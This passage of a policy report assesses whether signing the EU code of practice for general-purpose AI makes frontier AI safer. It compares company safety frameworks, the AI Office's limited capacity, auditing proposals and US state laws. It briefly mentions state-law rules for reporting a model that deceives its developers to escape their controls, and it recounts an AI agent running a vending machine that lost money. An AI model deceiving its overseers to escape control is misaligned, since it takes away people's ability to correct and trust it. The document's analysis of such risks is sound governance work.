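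The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may bring in information that companies would not volunteer. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

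The AI Office is short of staff, which gives it a practical reason to favour companies that send documents in a format it knows. The shortage also limits how many extra requests it can make to non-signatories, because its staff have to read every answer.

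## Does signing make frontier AI safer?

Signing probably makes frontier AI a little safer, but no study has isolated its effect. Such a study would be hard to design because the companies that signed were also preparing for the AI Act itself and for new state laws in the US. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have rarely even checked whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audits exist. The answer therefore rests on an argument about incentives and some indirect evidence.

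### The case for signing

A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes, and xAI did so in 2025. In the February version of its framework, xAI promised that outside red teams, people who try to break a system's defences, would test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may also provide" such teams with unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases to "we may notify". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tracked these changes and found no clear justification for them.

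xAI published the weaker version about three weeks after it accepted the code's safety chapter, so a signature doesn't stop a company from rewriting its public policy. But xAI now owes the AI Office a framework that meets the chapter's requirements, whatever the public version says, and the Commission can demand documents that show how xAI applies it.

Anthropic's experience shows how narrow this protection is. In February 2026 the company removed its Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause development unilaterally, and explained why at length. It keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can weaken the policy without changing the framework.

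The code also gives the AI Office information that the public never sees, above all the Model Reports. Few governments get anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of provisions on risk assessment require a company to share the result with a named authority. A report has some use even if nobody reads it when it arrives, because after an accident the regulator can compare what the company predicted with what happened.

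The third part of the case is about competition. A company that holds back a model for a month of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit asks seven experts to grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause near dangerous thresholds. Some made the pledges depend on what competitors do. If every serious rival had to do the same tests, each company would risk losing fewer customers by testing carefully.

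This argument is weaker because Meta and the Chinese developers haven't signed, but Article 55 still binds any of them that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. Most of the common minimum standard therefore comes from the law, and the code makes that standard more definite for the companies that sign.

### Companies set their own limits

Critics object that signatories largely set their own thresholds and judge whether they meet them. The published frameworks support this objection. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept.

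Companies also differ on what counts as a disaster. Anthropic's compliance framework covers harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet only the first definition.

The code does push against this. Because it requires measurable tiers, the AI Office can reject a threshold that consists only of the word "severe". A common numerical limit would be better, but it isn't clear that anyone knew how to write one in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that combined the best practice from all 12 frameworks would still score only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, and they suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. They scored the documents rather than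 the companies' conduct, so a company with good practices but a vaguely written framework would score badly.

### Changes between the drafts

In March 2025 the third draft provoked protests because it required every signatory to assess some risks but only asked them to consider others, including discrimination. Civil society groups called this a "downgrade" in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), a digital-rights organisation. In response to the argument that the code should build on frameworks many companies already used, they wrote that all but one of the frameworks cited in support of the draft made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse content.

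Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament and the member states, wrote to Virkkunen in the same month, insisting that providers "must mandatorily assess and mitigate" these risks. They asked her to reject any code that did not protect fundamental rights and democracy.

The final July text partly reversed the March draft's change by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, rather than asking them to consider those risks. It still names only four risks that every signatory must assess, and discrimination is not one of them. A company that looks for discrimination and concludes that it isn't a systemic risk doesn't have to assess it further.

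Many critics blamed lobbying. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on how large technology companies weakened the rules. Privileged access to the process is a fair complaint, but lobbying can't fully explain the outcome, because the last revision moved towards the critics' position on fundamental rights.

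### How much was new

Much of the safety chapter resembles what leading companies already said they did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents this overlap for the third draft. For each measure in the draft's 16 safety commitments, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. These passages can show that a measure has a precedent in the industry, but not that a company does what its documents describe.

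OpenAI's account supports the objection. In July 2026, as it had a year earlier, OpenAI presented the code as a continuation of its existing work. It pointed to its Frontier Governance Framework but named no test or safeguard introduced because it had signed.

Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published five months after the code, found that companies' practices fell below the code's standard. The two findings are compatible because companies had written about most of the measures but had not carried them all out. The clearest gap is in independent review. Almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some outside testing of OpenAI's models ended only after the models were in broad use inside the company. A signatory that took the code's rules on outside evaluators seriously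 would have to change some of these practices.

Writing companies' existing practices into the code also has some value, because companies drop good practices when competition gets harder, as they did with the pause pledges. A signatory that drops a practice covered by the code has to answer to a regulator.

### What Anthropic, Meta and xAI publish

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four risks named in the code and sets two levels of dangerous capability for each. It describes the levels in words, and its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory.

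Meta refused to sign, but its Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026 is substantial. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but not manipulation. It is more concrete than Anthropic's in one respect, because Meta uses scores on cyber benchmarks to help decide whether a model is high risk. It has no comparable test for chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also complained that the framework gives the board no power over releases.

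xAI's framework, which as of June 2026 it had not updated since August 2025, sets a harm threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It models threats in detail only for biological and chemical weapons, and does not say who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The reviewers gave the three companies' frameworks a B-, a C- and a D respectively, so on paper the company that refused to sign did better than one that had accepted the whole safety chapter.

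The best public evidence of the code's influence is how companies' frameworks treat manipulation. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the 12 frameworks, only Google DeepMind's covered all four kinds of risk they looked for, including manipulation. Anthropic, which signed the code, now covers manipulation in the framework it wrote for its legal duties, while Meta, which did not sign, does not cover it. This suggests the code had some effect, but the evidence is limited to a handful of companies and one category of risk, and adding a category to a document is easier than reducing the risk.

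### Signing for the reputation

A company can advertise its signature without changing its conduct. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. Mistral signed the whole code, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework and ranked it last of nine companies. Meta came fourth, ahead of Mistral and xAI.

The top three companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all signed the code, but this doesn't show that signing made them safer. Anthropic and OpenAI also led the earlier comparison by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, with frameworks the companies had written before the code was finished, so careful companies may have been more willing to sign. The index also counts signing the code as one of its 37 indicators, which gives signatories a small advantage.

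The code doesn't require Mistral and xAI to publish a full framework, and they may have sent the AI Office better documents than the public has seen. Because such documents aren't public, it is hard to tell a serious signatory from one that signed for the reputation. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of incidents, although it had already promised in the code to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It may have been describing only its voluntary policies. By the end of July it was citing its governance frameworks as a guide to incident response.

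### AI agents

The code is poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran in the company's office. Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with a second agent as chief executive, did much better in the office, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal.

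The sums were trivial, but what happened in the provider's own office did not reliably predict what would happen elsewhere. The code relies heavily on the provider's assessment of a model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools that other firms connect to it and on the people who try to exploit it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a single model or system miss risks that appear in use, and that it becomes unclear whether the provider, the firm that builds the agent or the firm that runs it is responsible. A signatory may have to update its Model Report only every six months, which is slow for a product whose tools can change in a day.

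They do credit the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which the Act covers only briefly. Most of their criticism is of the Act, and refusing to sign the code would not fix the problems they see there. Signing would also do little about the ordinary failures they discuss, such as unreliable work and careless handling of personal data, unless these grew into systemic risks.

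### Checking what companies declare

A regulator that receives a Model Report still has to take much of it on trust, which is the main concern of the open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarised. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, who wrote the letter, and supporters such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information by evaluating models itself and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

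These critics overlap. Russell was one of the seven reviewers for the 2026 index, and *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work with The Future Society. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but they are right about verification. If a company reported its safety tests too favourably, the AI Office would need access to the model, or an insider's tip, to find out.

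*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the models they use internally. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Only the fourth would rule out serious deception, and neither it nor the third is feasible yet. More money for the AI Office would therefore help, but it couldn't yet enable the Office to rule out serious deception.

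### What the code adds to American state law

California's SB 53 already binds large frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027, whether or not they sign the EU Code.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Company must publish it | Company must publish it |
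| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Independent checks | Outside evaluators test models, with two exceptions; no audit of the whole company | No independent audit required | No independent audit required |

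The state laws do more for the public because they let people read the frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The Commission can impose far larger fines, but only for breaches of the Act.

The code mainly adds more detailed confidential reporting and outside testing. It also covers some harms that the American definitions would usually miss. Both states limit catastrophic risk to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so their definitions would rarely cover a slow campaign to manipulate voters.

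The state laws and the code each cover some incidents that the other might not. Under the state laws, a company must report that a model deceived its developers to escape their controls if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody was hurt, whereas the code's reporting deadlines might not cover such a case. If thieves copied a model's parameters and nobody was injured, a signatory of the code would have five days to tell the AI Office, but neither state law would require a report of the theft alone.
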